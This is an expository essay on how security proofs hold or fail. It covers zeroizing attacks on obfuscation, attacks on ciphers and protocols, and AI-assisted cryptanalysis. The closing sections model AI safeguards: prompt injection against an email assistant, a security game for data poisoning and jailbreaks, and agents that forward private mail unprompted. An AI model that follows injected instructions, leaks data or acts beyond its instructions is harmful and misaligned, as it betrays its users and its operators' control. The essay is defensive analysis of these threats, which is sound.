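Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. Cryptographers often aim for a precise but weaker version called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, an adversary who receives an obfuscated copy of one should be unable to tell which one was obfuscated, much as the adversary in the encryption game cannot tell which message the challenger encrypted.

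Several early obfuscation designs relied on a multilinear map, a scheme for encoding numbers so that anyone can add and multiply them without seeing them. Each multiplication moves the result up a level. At the top level, anyone can apply a zero-test, which is supposed to reveal only whether the hidden number is zero. To obfuscate a program, the designer turns it into a series of matrices (grids of numbers). The program's input determines which matrices to multiply, and the output depends on whether the product is zero. Users receive only encodings of the matrices, so they multiply those and run the zero-test on the result.

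Garg, Gentry and Halevi invented the first such map, GGH13, in 2013. In simplified form, it hides a number a as a + g·r, where g is a secret shared by all encodings and r is chosen at random for each encoding. An encoding of zero is therefore a multiple of g. The zero-test in effect divides by g and multiplies by another secret, h. The result is small if a is zero and almost certainly huge otherwise.

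With g = 7, r = 5 and h = 3, for example, an encoding of zero is 35 and the zero-test yields 15. The user is meant to learn only that the result is small, but the user can see the 15, which is h·r and so depends on the secret randomness. (The real scheme uses algebraic objects more complicated than whole numbers.)

Early security proofs for obfuscation used a generic model in which the zero-test returns only yes or no. "Zeroizing" attacks used the number that the real test leaks, so the proofs did not apply to them. *The MMap Strikes Back* (Ma and Zhandry, 2018) describes how researchers then published a series of ad hoc fixes, and others soon extended the attacks to get around them.

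Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry found that every efficient attack on GGH13 known in 2016 combined encodings to produce several top-level zeros, applied the zero-test to each, and used the leaked numbers to compute a multiple of g. The attacks differed only in what they did next. Miles, Sahai and Zhandry therefore proposed a model in which the adversary wins as soon as it has a multiple of g. It is called the weak multilinear map model because its map leaks.

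*Secure Obfuscation in a Weak Multilinear Map Model* (Garg, Miles and colleagues, 2016) gives the rules in detail. The model stores each encoding as an expression a + g·r, where g and r are unknowns, and gives the adversary only a handle, which it can use to refer to the encoding in requests. The adversary can use handles to add and multiply encodings as far as the levels allow. If it submits a top-level encoding of zero, it receives a handle to the encoding's expression divided by g, which represents the leak. Finally, the adversary submits a polynomial Q and wins if Q, applied to the leaked expressions, is a multiple of g but not identically zero.

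Suppose three zero-tests leak the expressions A, B and C, which equal r₁², r₁r₂ and r₂², apart from multiples of g. The adversary can submit Q = AC − B². The main parts cancel, because r₁²·r₂² − (r₁r₂)² = 0, and normally a non-zero multiple of g remains. A secure obfuscator must prevent every such cancellation.

To do so, Garg and colleagues place a block of random numbers next to the program's own numbers in each matrix. They then multiply the matrices by further random matrices that cancel between neighbours (Kilian randomization) and encode the results. The random blocks appear in the leaked expressions without changing the program's output. They prove that any winning Q would also have to cancel the outputs of programs made entirely of random matrices. Their hardness assumption is that no efficiently computable Q can do this.

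The assumption holds if matrix programs of this type can compute a pseudorandom function, one whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random numbers. A non-zero polynomial of degree d gives zero on random inputs modulo a prime p with probability at most d/p, a fact that Shoup's proof uses with d = 1. A non-zero polynomial that always gave zero on the function's outputs would therefore distinguish them from random numbers.

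This argument fails if d is close to p, so the model limits the degree of Q. Garg and colleagues think this limit barely restricts a real attacker. An attacker who does not yet know g has no known way to keep the numbers short without destroying the information they want, so a polynomial of enormous degree would produce numbers too long to write down.

The resulting obfuscator was the first with a proof of security against all efficient attacks then known on GGH13. That proof does not carry over to other multilinear maps, because the attacks on them use different arithmetic. Ma and Zhandry built a separate model for a map called CLT13 and proved existing obfuscators secure in it, although the same obfuscators are insecure in the GGH13 model.

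### The relation Q in GGH15

GGH15, a later map, has many variants, and the known attacks on them looked less alike. In this scheme the hidden values are matrices. Each stage of the computation has its own matrix, A₁, A₂ and so on, and an encoding of S₁ from stage 1 to stage 2 is a matrix D₁ with small entries that satisfies

A₁D₁ = S₁A₂ + E₁

where E₁ is a small random error and all arithmetic is modulo a large number. Combining it with an encoding D₂ of S₂ from stage 2 to stage 3 gives

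A₁D₁D₂ = S₁S₂A₃ + (E₁D₂ + S₁E₂)

If S₁S₂ is zero, only the part in brackets remains. It is small, so the zero-test correctly detects the zero. But the remainder contains S₁, one of the matrices the scheme is supposed to hide.

Bartusek, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Return of GGH15*, found that every known attack of this kind implied an equation between the leaked results, T, and the hidden values, S. In their model the adversary receives handles to T after each successful zero-test and then submits a polynomial Q(T, S). It wins if Q meets three conditions:

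1. Q is zero when T and S take their actual values.
2. With only the actual T filled in, Q is not zero for every possible S. The equation therefore reveals something about the hidden values.
3. With only the actual S filled in, Q is not zero for every possible T. The equation therefore depends on the leak.

The third condition excludes facts that users are allowed to learn. If an honest zero-test shows that a hidden number S₁ is zero, the polynomial Q = S₁ meets the first two conditions but fails the third because it does not use T. The model still counts equations that a real attacker would not know how to solve.

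An attacker can run any algorithm on the leaked numbers, not just evaluate a polynomial, so it wasn't obvious that the known attacks would fit. Bartusek and colleagues worked through an attack by Jean-Sébastien Coron and others on a method for several parties to agree on a key. The attacker arranges leaked numbers in a matrix W and finds a vector v for which vW = 0. Because of how GGH15 works, v also gives zero when multiplied by a column x of hidden values, and the attacker uses this to break the scheme.

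Because x is a combination of the columns of W, adding x to W as an extra column does not increase the rank, the number of independent columns. If W has full rank and is one column short of being square, the enlarged matrix is square and its determinant is zero. This determinant is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, so it can serve as Q.

In the smallest case, W is a single column with the leaked numbers 2 and 4, and x contains the hidden numbers 3 and 6. The determinant is Q = T₁S₂ − T₂S₁, which equals 2·6 − 4·3 = 0 for these numbers. Filling in only the leaked numbers gives the equation 2S₂ − 4S₁ = 0, so the attacker learns that the second hidden number is twice the first. Filling in only the hidden numbers turns Q into 6T₁ − 3T₂, which is nonzero for some T, so Q meets all three conditions.

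Real attacks may produce a matrix W of a different shape or of lower rank. The adversary then guesses the ranks and multiplies by random matrices to compress everything to a suitable square size. It guesses correctly reasonably often because there are few possible ranks.

### A protection that an attacker could cut off

Bartusek and colleagues then designed a variant of GGH15 to resist all such attacks. As in the GGH13 construction, random blocks make the leaked numbers unpredictable, but this time the designers attach a block B to the finished encoding D instead of to the hidden matrix:

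D is replaced by [ D 0 ; 0 B ]

Here the semicolon separates the upper and lower rows of blocks. In the model with one handle per matrix, the random blocks are enough for the security proof. In reality they would be useless, because anyone who received the matrix could see where D ended, cut B off and run the old attack on D. The adversary in the model cannot do this because it can only add and multiply whole encodings.

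The known attacks also added and multiplied whole encodings, so the model covered all of them. It failed to describe attacks on the new design because that design added a protective block, and removing the block gave attackers their first reason to cut up an encoding. People who add a safeguard to a system should therefore recheck the attack model with the safeguard in place.

Bartusek and colleagues responded by letting the adversary in the model work with individual entries of an encoding. They also changed the scheme to multiply each encoding on both sides by secret random matrices, which mix D with B and cancel when users combine encodings properly. They proved that access to the entries then gives the adversary no extra help, so the argument about whole encodings applies again.

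The proof then turns any successful attack into a polynomial that cancels the outputs of matrix programs, which contradicts an assumption very close to the one Garg and colleagues used. It also relies on a less familiar assumption, that a certain logic problem is hard, to ensure that each successful zero-test combines the results of only a manageable number of honest program runs.

Even the relaxed model excludes rounding and modular reduction of the leaked numbers, so it leaves out standard algorithms for attacking lattice-based encryption. Bartusek and colleagues defend this by comparing it with the random oracle model, which leaves out differential attacks on hash functions, and the generic group model, which leaves out some known attacks on elliptic curves. Designers can usually defeat those attacks with more rounds or larger numbers, whereas zeroizing attacks work however large the numbers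 are. This difference is a good reason to study zeroizing attacks separately, but designers still have to check every excluded attack by other means. Later attacks on some of these obfuscators did use steps that the models leave out.

The scheme has a separate proof, based on a well-studied lattice problem, that its encodings hide their contents from an adversary who cannot carry out a successful zero-test. The zeroizing model covers an adversary who can, but it assumes that the encodings leak nothing. Neither proof covers an adversary who combines information from the encodings and the zero-tests, and users of an obfuscated program have access to both.

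## How have such proofs fared against later attacks?

Attackers have since defeated several systems that came with proofs of this kind. In most cases the theorem was correct, but the attacker did something that one of its premises ruled out. It matters which premise failed, because designers can guard against some of these failures but can only leave a safety margin against others.

### Ciphers with proofs against differential attack

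In the early 1990s, Kaisa Nyberg and Lars Knudsen designed a prototype block cipher, with 64-bit blocks and six rounds, that they could prove resistant to differential cryptanalysis. Each round cubes a number in a finite field (a number system) with 2³³ elements. Cubing spreads differences about as evenly as any function can. Nyberg and Knudsen proved that, on average over the keys, a given input difference leads to a given output difference with probability at most 2⁻⁶¹. Unlike the original AES bound, theirs covers all the trails between two differences together.

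Thomas Jakobsen and Knudsen broke the cipher in *The Interpolation Attack on Block Ciphers* (1997) by taking differences of differences. For the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, the first differences are 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second are all 2, and the third are all 0. Repeated differences of any polynomial eventually become zero, and the lower its degree, the fewer repetitions this takes. Each output bit of the cubing step has degree only 2 in the input bits, and each round at most doubles the degree. By varying only half of the block, an attacker can keep some of the data entering the last round to degree at most 8, so its ninth differences are zero whatever the key. The attacker can then test guesses at the last round's key by checking for these zeros. The attack took 2⁹ = 512 chosen messages and about 2⁴¹ steps. Takeshi Shimoyama, Shiho Moriai and Toshinobu Kaneko soon halved the number of messages,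 cut the work to 2¹⁴ steps, and recovered every round key in 0.02 seconds on a workstation of the time.

Cubing is simple, which makes the differential bound easy to prove but also keeps the degree low. A designer who optimises a system for one theorem may weaken it against attacks the theorem doesn't cover.

Serge Vaudenay's cipher COCONUT98 had a more general theory behind it. The cipher has a middle step, between two sets of four ordinary rounds, that adds one secret number to the block and multiplies the result by another. Over all possible keys, this step turns a given difference into every other difference about equally often, so no difference passes through the whole cipher with a useful average probability. David Wagner broke the cipher in *The Boomerang Attack* (1999) with only 2¹⁶ texts. For any single key, the middle step always turns a given difference into the same new one. Wagner's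 attack compares four texts instead of two and relies only on the middle step changing the difference in two pairs in the same way, so the attacker never has to know the new difference. Vaudenay's theorem remains true, but it concerns pairs of texts and averages over keys.

Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance. The designers of AES allowed for them by adding four rounds beyond the six they knew how to attack, while the Nyberg–Knudsen prototype had no such margin.

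### Obfuscators attacked from outside their models

The proof for Garg and colleagues' obfuscator limits the adversary to a reasonable number of algebraic operations on encodings. Alice Pellet-Mary (2018), in *Quantum Attacks against Indistinguishability Obfuscators Proved Secure in the Weak Multilinear Map Model*, described an attack in which only one step needs a quantum computer. The attack first collects, in effect, the multiples of one of the multilinear map's secrets. Recovering the secret from these multiples is a known problem that a large quantum computer could solve in polynomial time, while the best classical methods take much longer. The attacker can then use the secret to combine parts of the obfuscated program that belong to different inputs, and learn things that honest use would never reveal.

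Designers can foresee this failure more easily than a new kind of cryptanalysis. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that quantum computers would solve some algebraic problems quickly, so readers can check whether a proof allows for quantum attacks.

*Statistical Zeroizing Attack* (Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs no unusual computing power. It targets obfuscation built on the map GGH15. In the proofs for GGH15, an attack succeeds only if it produces an exact equation between leaked and hidden values. Cheon and colleagues instead measured how widely the leaked numbers were spread. Suppose the numbers average zero under either of two programs, but their standard deviation is 10 under one and 12 under the other. Anyone who collects a thousand of them can tell which program produced them, even if no useful equation links them to the secrets. This defeats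 the obfuscation, which is meant to make the two programs indistinguishable. The attack broke one obfuscator at the settings its designers had recommended as optimal. It also broke the scheme of Bartusek and colleagues for some parameters at which their algebraic proof still holds.

A proof can also fail because somebody replaces a component. In *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13*, Coron, Lee and colleagues attacked versions of six obfuscators that used the map CLT13, including a version of the one by Garg and colleagues. They began with a program that outputs zero on every input and rewrote its evaluation as a product of factors that they could vary separately. This gave them enough zero-test results to compute CLT13's secret primes with linear algebra. They could then recover the randomized program behind the encodings. The attack applies to "single-input"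 versions, in which each step of the program reads one input bit.

Garg and colleagues' proof covered only GGH13. The two maps' zero-tests leak different information, even though the maps look interchangeable to a programmer because both offer addition, multiplication and a zero-test.

### Hash functions whose code the attacker can read

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed a signature scheme that is secure in the random oracle model but insecure with any real hash function. In the model, the adversary can query the hash function but has no program that computes it, whereas the program for a real hash function is public. Roughly, they took a secure signature scheme and added a trapdoor, so that the signer reveals the secret key if the message to be signed is a program that correctly computes the hash function. The adversary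 can almost never trigger this with a random oracle, because a random function has no short program, but can get the key with any real hash function by submitting its published code.

No sensible designer would add this trapdoor, and defenders of the model could long say that every such counterexample was artificial. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov (2025) ended that defence in *How to Prove False Statements* by attacking a popular type of protocol, in which one party runs a program and convinces others of its output without their having to rerun it. In the interactive version, the verifier sends random challenges that the prover cannot predict. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the interaction by computing each challenge as a hash of the messages so far.

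Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that computes the hash function itself. The program can therefore work out the challenges and arrange its calculation to suit them, so the verifier accepts a false output. They also showed how to take any program and any desired output and write a second program that behaves identically to the first but comes with a proof of that output that the verifier accepts. A buyer could not detect this by testing the second program's behaviour.

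The attack works for every choice of hash function, so a better one would not help. Designers can instead restrict which programs the protocol accepts, for example by excluding those long enough to compute the hash. The random oracle proof does not indicate that such a restriction is necessary, because no program can compute a random oracle.

### Missing details and plain mistakes

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both parties. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described an attack, KRACK, that violates neither property.

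Messages sometimes get lost, so the access point may resend the third one. Many devices responded to the repeat by reinstalling the same key and resetting the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different. They then encrypted new packets with bits they had already used. An eavesdropper could combine two such packets to cancel out the encryption and compare their contents. The key stayed secret, but the proof had only described how the two parties agree on a key, not when a device starts using it. Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates that stop a device from reinstalling a key already in use.

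Some proofs are wrong. OCB2, a method that encrypts data and also protects it from tampering, had a published proof from 2004 and later became an international standard. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Akiko Inoue, Tetsu Iwata and colleagues, 2019) identified a gap in the proof and turned it into an attack. After seeing the encryption of a single message of their choice, an attacker could forge another that the recipient would accept. The error had gone unnoticed for about 14 years, although specialists had studied the scheme closely. Software that checks every step of a proof can catch mistakes like this one. It wouldn't have caught the flaw behind KRACK, because the steps of the Wi-Fi proof were correct but its description of the protocol was incomplete.

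### Proofs that held

The theorem that every four-round AES trail has at least 25 active S-boxes still stands, and later work has strengthened it. Daemen and Rijmen bounded single trails but left open whether many trails could combine to make one difference likely. Liam Keliher and Jiayuan Sui (2007) calculated the exact worst case for two rounds. Combined with an earlier theorem, their result limits the average probability of any four-round differential to about 2⁻¹¹³. This bound replaces an informal argument about independent trails with a proof, though it is weaker than the 2⁻¹⁵⁰ bound for a single trail and does not by itself rule out a distinguishing attack that uses an extremely large amount of data.

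Other kinds of attack have made some progress against AES. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger (2011) found an attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that is only about four times faster than trying every key. Alex Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009) did far better against AES-256, which has a 256-bit key. Their attack takes about 2⁹⁹·⁵ steps, but it needs data encrypted under four keys with known relationships between them. The trail theorem assumes that both messages in a pair are encrypted under the same key, so it does not apply to this attack. Systems that choose their keys at random don't give attackers related keys.

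The weak multilinear map model passed a test soon after its publication. In *Cryptanalyses of Candidate Branching Program Obfuscators*, Chen, Gentry and Halevi attacked the first general-purpose obfuscator, from 2013. Earlier zeroizing attacks had not worked on this design when it used GGH13, because its matrices contain random entries. The new attack works on programs whose steps split into consecutive sections that share no input bits. It first recovers multiples of the secret g, then extracts information about secret multipliers that are supposed to stop a user from mixing parts meant for different inputs.

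Chen and colleagues note that this attack cannot break schemes proven secure in the weak model, because its first step already counts there as a win for the adversary. One of the later steps uses techniques that do not seem to fit the model at all, which they call "a cautionary tale" about relying too much on such proofs. The proofs held because the model counts finding a multiple of g as a win, so they did not depend on what an attacker could do afterwards.

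The result also shows that part of a proved design may not stop an attack when used without the rest. The random blocks that Garg and colleagues added stop this attack only when combined with "dual-input" programs, in which each step reads two input bits.

As of 2018, the models for the multilinear maps GGH13 and CLT13 also covered later classical attacks on obfuscators built from those maps. Two years is a short test, but attackers had been trying hard.

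### Koblitz and Menezes against provable security

*Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, started a long dispute. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and produces misleading papers. They criticized loose reductions, and objected that readers take a theorem about a narrow model as a general assurance and that specialists rarely check long proofs with care.

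A flawed security proof can do harm by leading a designer to remove a working protection. This happened with HMQV, a key agreement protocol that Hugo Krawczyk proposed in 2005 as an improvement on the older MQV, which had no proof. HMQV's proof seemed to make certain checks on incoming public keys unnecessary, so Krawczyk left them out to save time. Menezes then found mistakes in the proof and realistic attacks that recovered a user's long-term private key. Restoring the checks stopped the attacks but also removed the speed advantage over MQV.

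Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what theoretical research in cryptography claims, and that nothing can replace rigorous analysis. On this view, reading more into a theorem than it states is the reader's mistake, and a flawed proof should be replaced with a correct one. Damgård defended loose reductions on more practical grounds, arguing that they still rule out most design errors.

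The criticism of how people use proofs has held up well. COCONUT98, OCB2 and HMQV show that the word "proved" can make people less careful. But Koblitz and Menezes sometimes seem to prefer experienced judgement backed by years of failed attacks, and that has a worse record where the two can be compared. The obfuscation designers who relied on it before 2016 saw their repairs fail repeatedly, and the older version of PKCS#1 had no reduction to expose the leak through its error messages. Stating a premise also makes it possible to notice when it fails, as when Vanhoef and Piessens identified exactly which step the Wi-Fi proof had omitted.

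### HAWK, AES and an undisclosed weakness

AI models now do some of the attacking. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two results that the company's researchers obtained with the model Claude Mythos Preview.

The more serious attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation by NIST. HAWK is meant to resist quantum computers, and its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack lowers the estimated number of elementary operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024, which are both still impractical. For HAWK-256, a smaller version, the estimate fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, which is easily feasible. The number of operations still grows exponentially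 with key size, and the attack does not extend to other lattice schemes. Mythos Preview developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours.

HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, though Qtonic Quantum points out that Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. The scheme had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. A reduction cannot protect against this failure, because if the underlying problem turns out to be 2⁴² times easier than people thought, the guarantee shrinks by the same factor. HAWK's underlying problem was only a few years old, so Damgård's advice to rely on well-studied problems applies.

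The other July result improved an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the attack as a constant factor better than work from 2013 and far from practical. When Daemen and Rijmen submitted their design, the best attack reached six rounds. Attackers have gained one round in the 28 years since, even with the help of a strong AI model, apart from the small saving against the full cipher.

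A third set of findings is harder to assess because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the methods or named the affected systems. The companies said in December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They and the US government say there is no immediate threat to the public. thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The public evidence does not show whether P-256 is affected, but if it is, someone may have found the kind of non-generic algorithm that Shoup's theorem does not cover.

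### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The results are relevant to two NIST standards meant to replace today's public-key cryptography: ML-KEM, which lets two parties establish a shared key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely largely on a problem called learning with errors, in which the attacker must recover secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong.

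Writing out enough random equations takes a lot of space, so both standards use structured lattices, where a few numbers determine many equations. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, 1,024 numbers replace the 262,144 that an unstructured lattice would need. The proofs must therefore assume that the structured problem is also hard, although the structure might help an attacker.

The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of these structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the structure does help a quantum computer, at least for very large lattices. A quasi-polynomial running time grows like 2 raised to the power (log n)ᶜ for some constant c. This is eventually far smaller than an exponential time such as 2ⁿ, but n can have to be very large first. If c were 4, the two times would be equal at n = 65,536, and the quasi-polynomial algorithm would be slower at the smaller sizes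 used in practice, such as the n = 256 of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Anthropic gave a draft to outside cryptographers on 16 November, and 21 of them, working as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published an assessment alongside the papers. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports their estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far less computation and are already impractical. The new algorithm's advantage also appears only as n grows, but the standards keep n fixed and gain security by adding blocks of that size.

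The results nevertheless weaken the case for structured lattices. Anthropic said the results reduce its long-term confidence in these lattices and called the algorithm a limited signal that further weaknesses could turn up. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026), by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, had already pointed out that a polynomial-time quantum attack breaks Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data, one of the most cited in the field, when it uses the standard structure. Bernstein complained that defenders kept narrowing their claim about which structured lattices were safe, most recently to those made of two or more blocks. The November algorithm also applies to some of these. Separately, CIRG noted recent attacks that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time on structured lattices.

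The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, partly by showing how a solution to one lattice problem would help to solve another, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured systems. The failed search shows only what one strong attacker could not do in 2026, whereas a theorem connecting two problems will still hold after the model that found it is superseded.

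CIRG concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". It expects improvements soon and, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*, cautions that they could change this assessment. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December. CIRG recommends continuing to adopt them, at the highest security level each application can support, because quantum computers could break today's systems with far fewer resources. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes that depend on different mathematical problems. An attacker has to break both schemes to read a message protected by a well-designed hybrid.

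## How is a threat model for an AI safeguard written down?

When attackers got around the proofs for ciphers and obfuscators, cryptographers could usually tell which premise had failed, because somebody had written the premises down. A threat model does the same for an AI safeguard. Take an assistant that reads a user's unread emails and summarises them. Its threat model might look like this:

| Part | The email assistant |
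|---|---|
| Asset | The user's mail, and the ability to send messages from the account |
| Attacker's goal | Get private mail sent to a stranger, or mislead the user about what an email says |
| Knowledge | The full design, including the defences, but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) |
| Access | Can email the user and can practise on an account of their own, but can't change the user's request or the training data |
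| Budget | 10,000 practice runs |
| Attempts | 20 emails to the real user |
| Rule for success | The assistant sends mail to an address the user didn't name, or gives a false or useless summary |

The numbers here are only an example, but a real threat model needs specific numbers too. If each email has at most a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds is at most 2 percent. For 1,000 emails, the same calculation gives a bound of 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

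The NIST taxonomy (current edition March 2025) helps fill in the table. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into making a system unavailable, making it perform wrongly, extracting private information and, for generative AI, getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, which they call misuse. They also classify attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the model, black-box attackers know almost nothing and can only use it, and gray-box attackers know something in between, such as the model's architecture but not its weights.

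A threat model covers harm that an attacker causes. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, and US agencies now treat that as a separate problem. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance from October 2026 that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. For example, a proof that an assistant resists prompt injection is relevant when a malicious email tries to make it forward private mail, but not when the assistant forwards the mail unprompted.

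### The AIOracle game

Villa and colleagues turn descriptions like this one into a security game. They use the name AIOracle for any AI system, such as a chatbot, classifier or agent, that learns from data and then answers requests.

The learning phase has one or more rounds, such as pre-training followed by fine-tuning. In each round, one algorithm selects training data and another uses the data to update the model. In the inference phase, the system computes

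result = INFER(prompt, context, model)

The prompt is the user's request. The context is whatever else the model receives, such as the developer's instructions or retrieved documents. A predicate φ, a rule that returns true or false, determines whether a result is acceptable for a given prompt and context.

A set of flags called ATK specifies what the adversary may do. The flags correspond fairly well to NIST's categories:

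| Flag | What the adversary may do | NIST's term | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| `see_model` | Inspect the model | White-box knowledge | Gradient-based jailbreak |
| `inject_learn` | Replace training data | Training data control | Data poisoning |
| `inject_infer` | Write the context | Resource control | Prompt injection |
| `black_box` | Run the model on chosen inputs | Query access | Jailbreak by trial and error |

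The first two flags can apply to some rounds of learning and not others. The game then goes as follows:

1. The system goes through its learning rounds. Where the flags allow it, the adversary inspects the model or replaces the data.
2. The adversary studies or queries the finished model, again if the flags allow it.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt and, with `inject_infer`, a context.
4. The system computes the result.
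5. The adversary wins if φ is false, unless the win was trivial.

A second predicate, ψ, identifies trivial wins. An adversary who controls the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. The wrong answer would show only that the model learns what people teach it, so ψ excludes this win.

Even without an attacker, an AI system sometimes gives bad answers. Villa and colleagues call a system p-complete if its results satisfy φ with probability at least p when nobody interferes with the learning, and they measure the adversary's success against that baseline:

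Adv = Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p)

If the email assistant is 0.97-complete and an adversary makes it fail in 40 percent of games, the advantage is 0.37. The system is ε-secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε, so its failure rate under attack is at most ε + (1 − p). Designers should report both p and ε, because a system that is 0.97-complete is also 0.80-complete, and against that lower baseline the same attack has an advantage of only 0.20.

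Completeness is a strict requirement because any efficient algorithm may choose the prompt and context in the completeness test, as long as it doesn't see or query the trained model. Even a program that copies a well-known prompt injection from the internet is allowed. Villa and colleagues point out that the completeness test is the security game with only `inject_infer` switched on. Attacks that need no access to the model therefore lower p, and the advantage measures only what the adversary gains from seeing the model, querying it or tampering with its training.

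### The email assistant in the game

For the email assistant, ATK = {`inject_infer`, `black_box`}. If the company published the model's weights, `see_model` would have to be added. The adversary can't touch the training data, so ψ is always false. The success rule splits into two predicates, and φ is true only if both are:

- φ₁ is true if the assistant sends no mail except to addresses in the user's prompt.
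- φ₂ is true if the summary is accurate and useful.

A short program can check φ₁ by comparing addresses. No program can check φ₂ reliably.

Writing φ₁ out also makes gaps in it easier to spot. Vassilev and colleagues describe prompt injections that leak private data by making the model open an attacker's web address. Such an attack sends no mail, so φ₁ would have to cover web requests as well.

The game leaves out some of the detail in the table. The real attacker writes a few of the emails in the inbox, but the adversary in the game writes the prompt and the entire context, which may include the developer's own instructions. (A designer can protect the instructions by making them a fixed part of INFER.) The adversary's extra control makes the game harder for the defender to win, so a proof would still cover the real attacker, but an assistant could fail the game and be safe enough in practice.

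The flags are also coarse. Villa and colleagues leave out gray-box attackers, and no flag lets the adversary edit the weights directly, as anyone can with a downloaded model. The flags can represent fine-tuning through a company's own service, as `inject_learn` in the last round.

The definition also sets no specific budget, because it covers every adversary that runs in polynomial time. In cryptography, this means the running time grows at a moderate rate as the key gets longer. A trained model has no key length, so the limits in the table, such as 10,000 practice runs, would be more meaningful for a particular assistant.

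### Combining a generator with a checker

Many AI products use one model to write an answer and another to check it. Villa and colleagues prove a theorem about this design. They call the generating model the creative AIOracle and the checking model the boring one.

In the email assistant, the generator could be responsible for writing a good summary (φ₂) and the checker for ensuring that no mail goes to strangers (φ₁). The checker receives the prompt, the context and the proposed result, and outputs "accept" or "reject". If it accepts, the system returns the proposed result. Otherwise, the system returns an empty answer.

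Suppose the checker is p₁-complete and ε₁-secure for its predicate, and the generator is p₂-complete and ε₂-secure for its own, against adversaries with the same flags. According to the theorem, the combination satisfies both predicates with these bounds:

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

Pr[adversary wins] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)

The proof is a reduction that turns an adversary against the combination into an adversary against either part. The new adversary trains the other part itself, then runs the original adversary on the pair. If every failure of the combination is a failure of at least one part, the combination's failure probability is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities.

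If both parts are 0.99-complete and 0.01-secure, the combination works at least 98 percent of the time in the completeness test, and an adversary wins at most 4 percent of the time. If both were only 0.6-complete, the theorem would guarantee that the combination works just 20 percent of the time. Because each part has a different job, we can't multiply two 1 percent failure rates to get 1 in 10,000. That would require both parts to guard against the same thing and to fail independently.

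In the checker's security game, the adversary chooses both the prompt and the proposed result. The checker therefore has to correctly judge any pair the adversary can come up with, including results that the generator would never write.

The theorem also seems to need an unstated condition. Suppose the generator always writes an excellent summary but also always tries to send a copy to a stranger, and the checker rejects every result. Each part does its job perfectly, but the combination fails because the user gets only empty answers, which are useless and so violate φ₂. One remedy is to require that the generator rarely propose anything the checker should reject. Even without this condition, the part of the theorem that matters most for safety holds, because mail can reach a stranger only if the checker wrongly accepts a result.

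### Why encryption is easier

In the encryption game, the challenger determines the winner by comparing two bits. Nobody can determine the winner of the AIOracle game this way, because a program cannot compute φ. Villa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant about their next meeting and gets the correct but useless answer that it is the one after the current meeting.

Researchers who test safeguards therefore use a stand-in for φ. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, writes it as a function Judge(response, request) that is true if the response fulfils the harmful request. The function takes the original request rather than the jailbreak prompt because the attacker may have disguised the prompt beyond recognition. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, counts an attack as successful only if the prompt gets past the defence and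 the response is harmful. Its threat model excludes images, poisoned training data and prompt injection, and assumes that the attacker sees no output until the defence has decided. The results are therefore little evidence of how safe an assistant that reads email would be, since emails can carry prompt injections.

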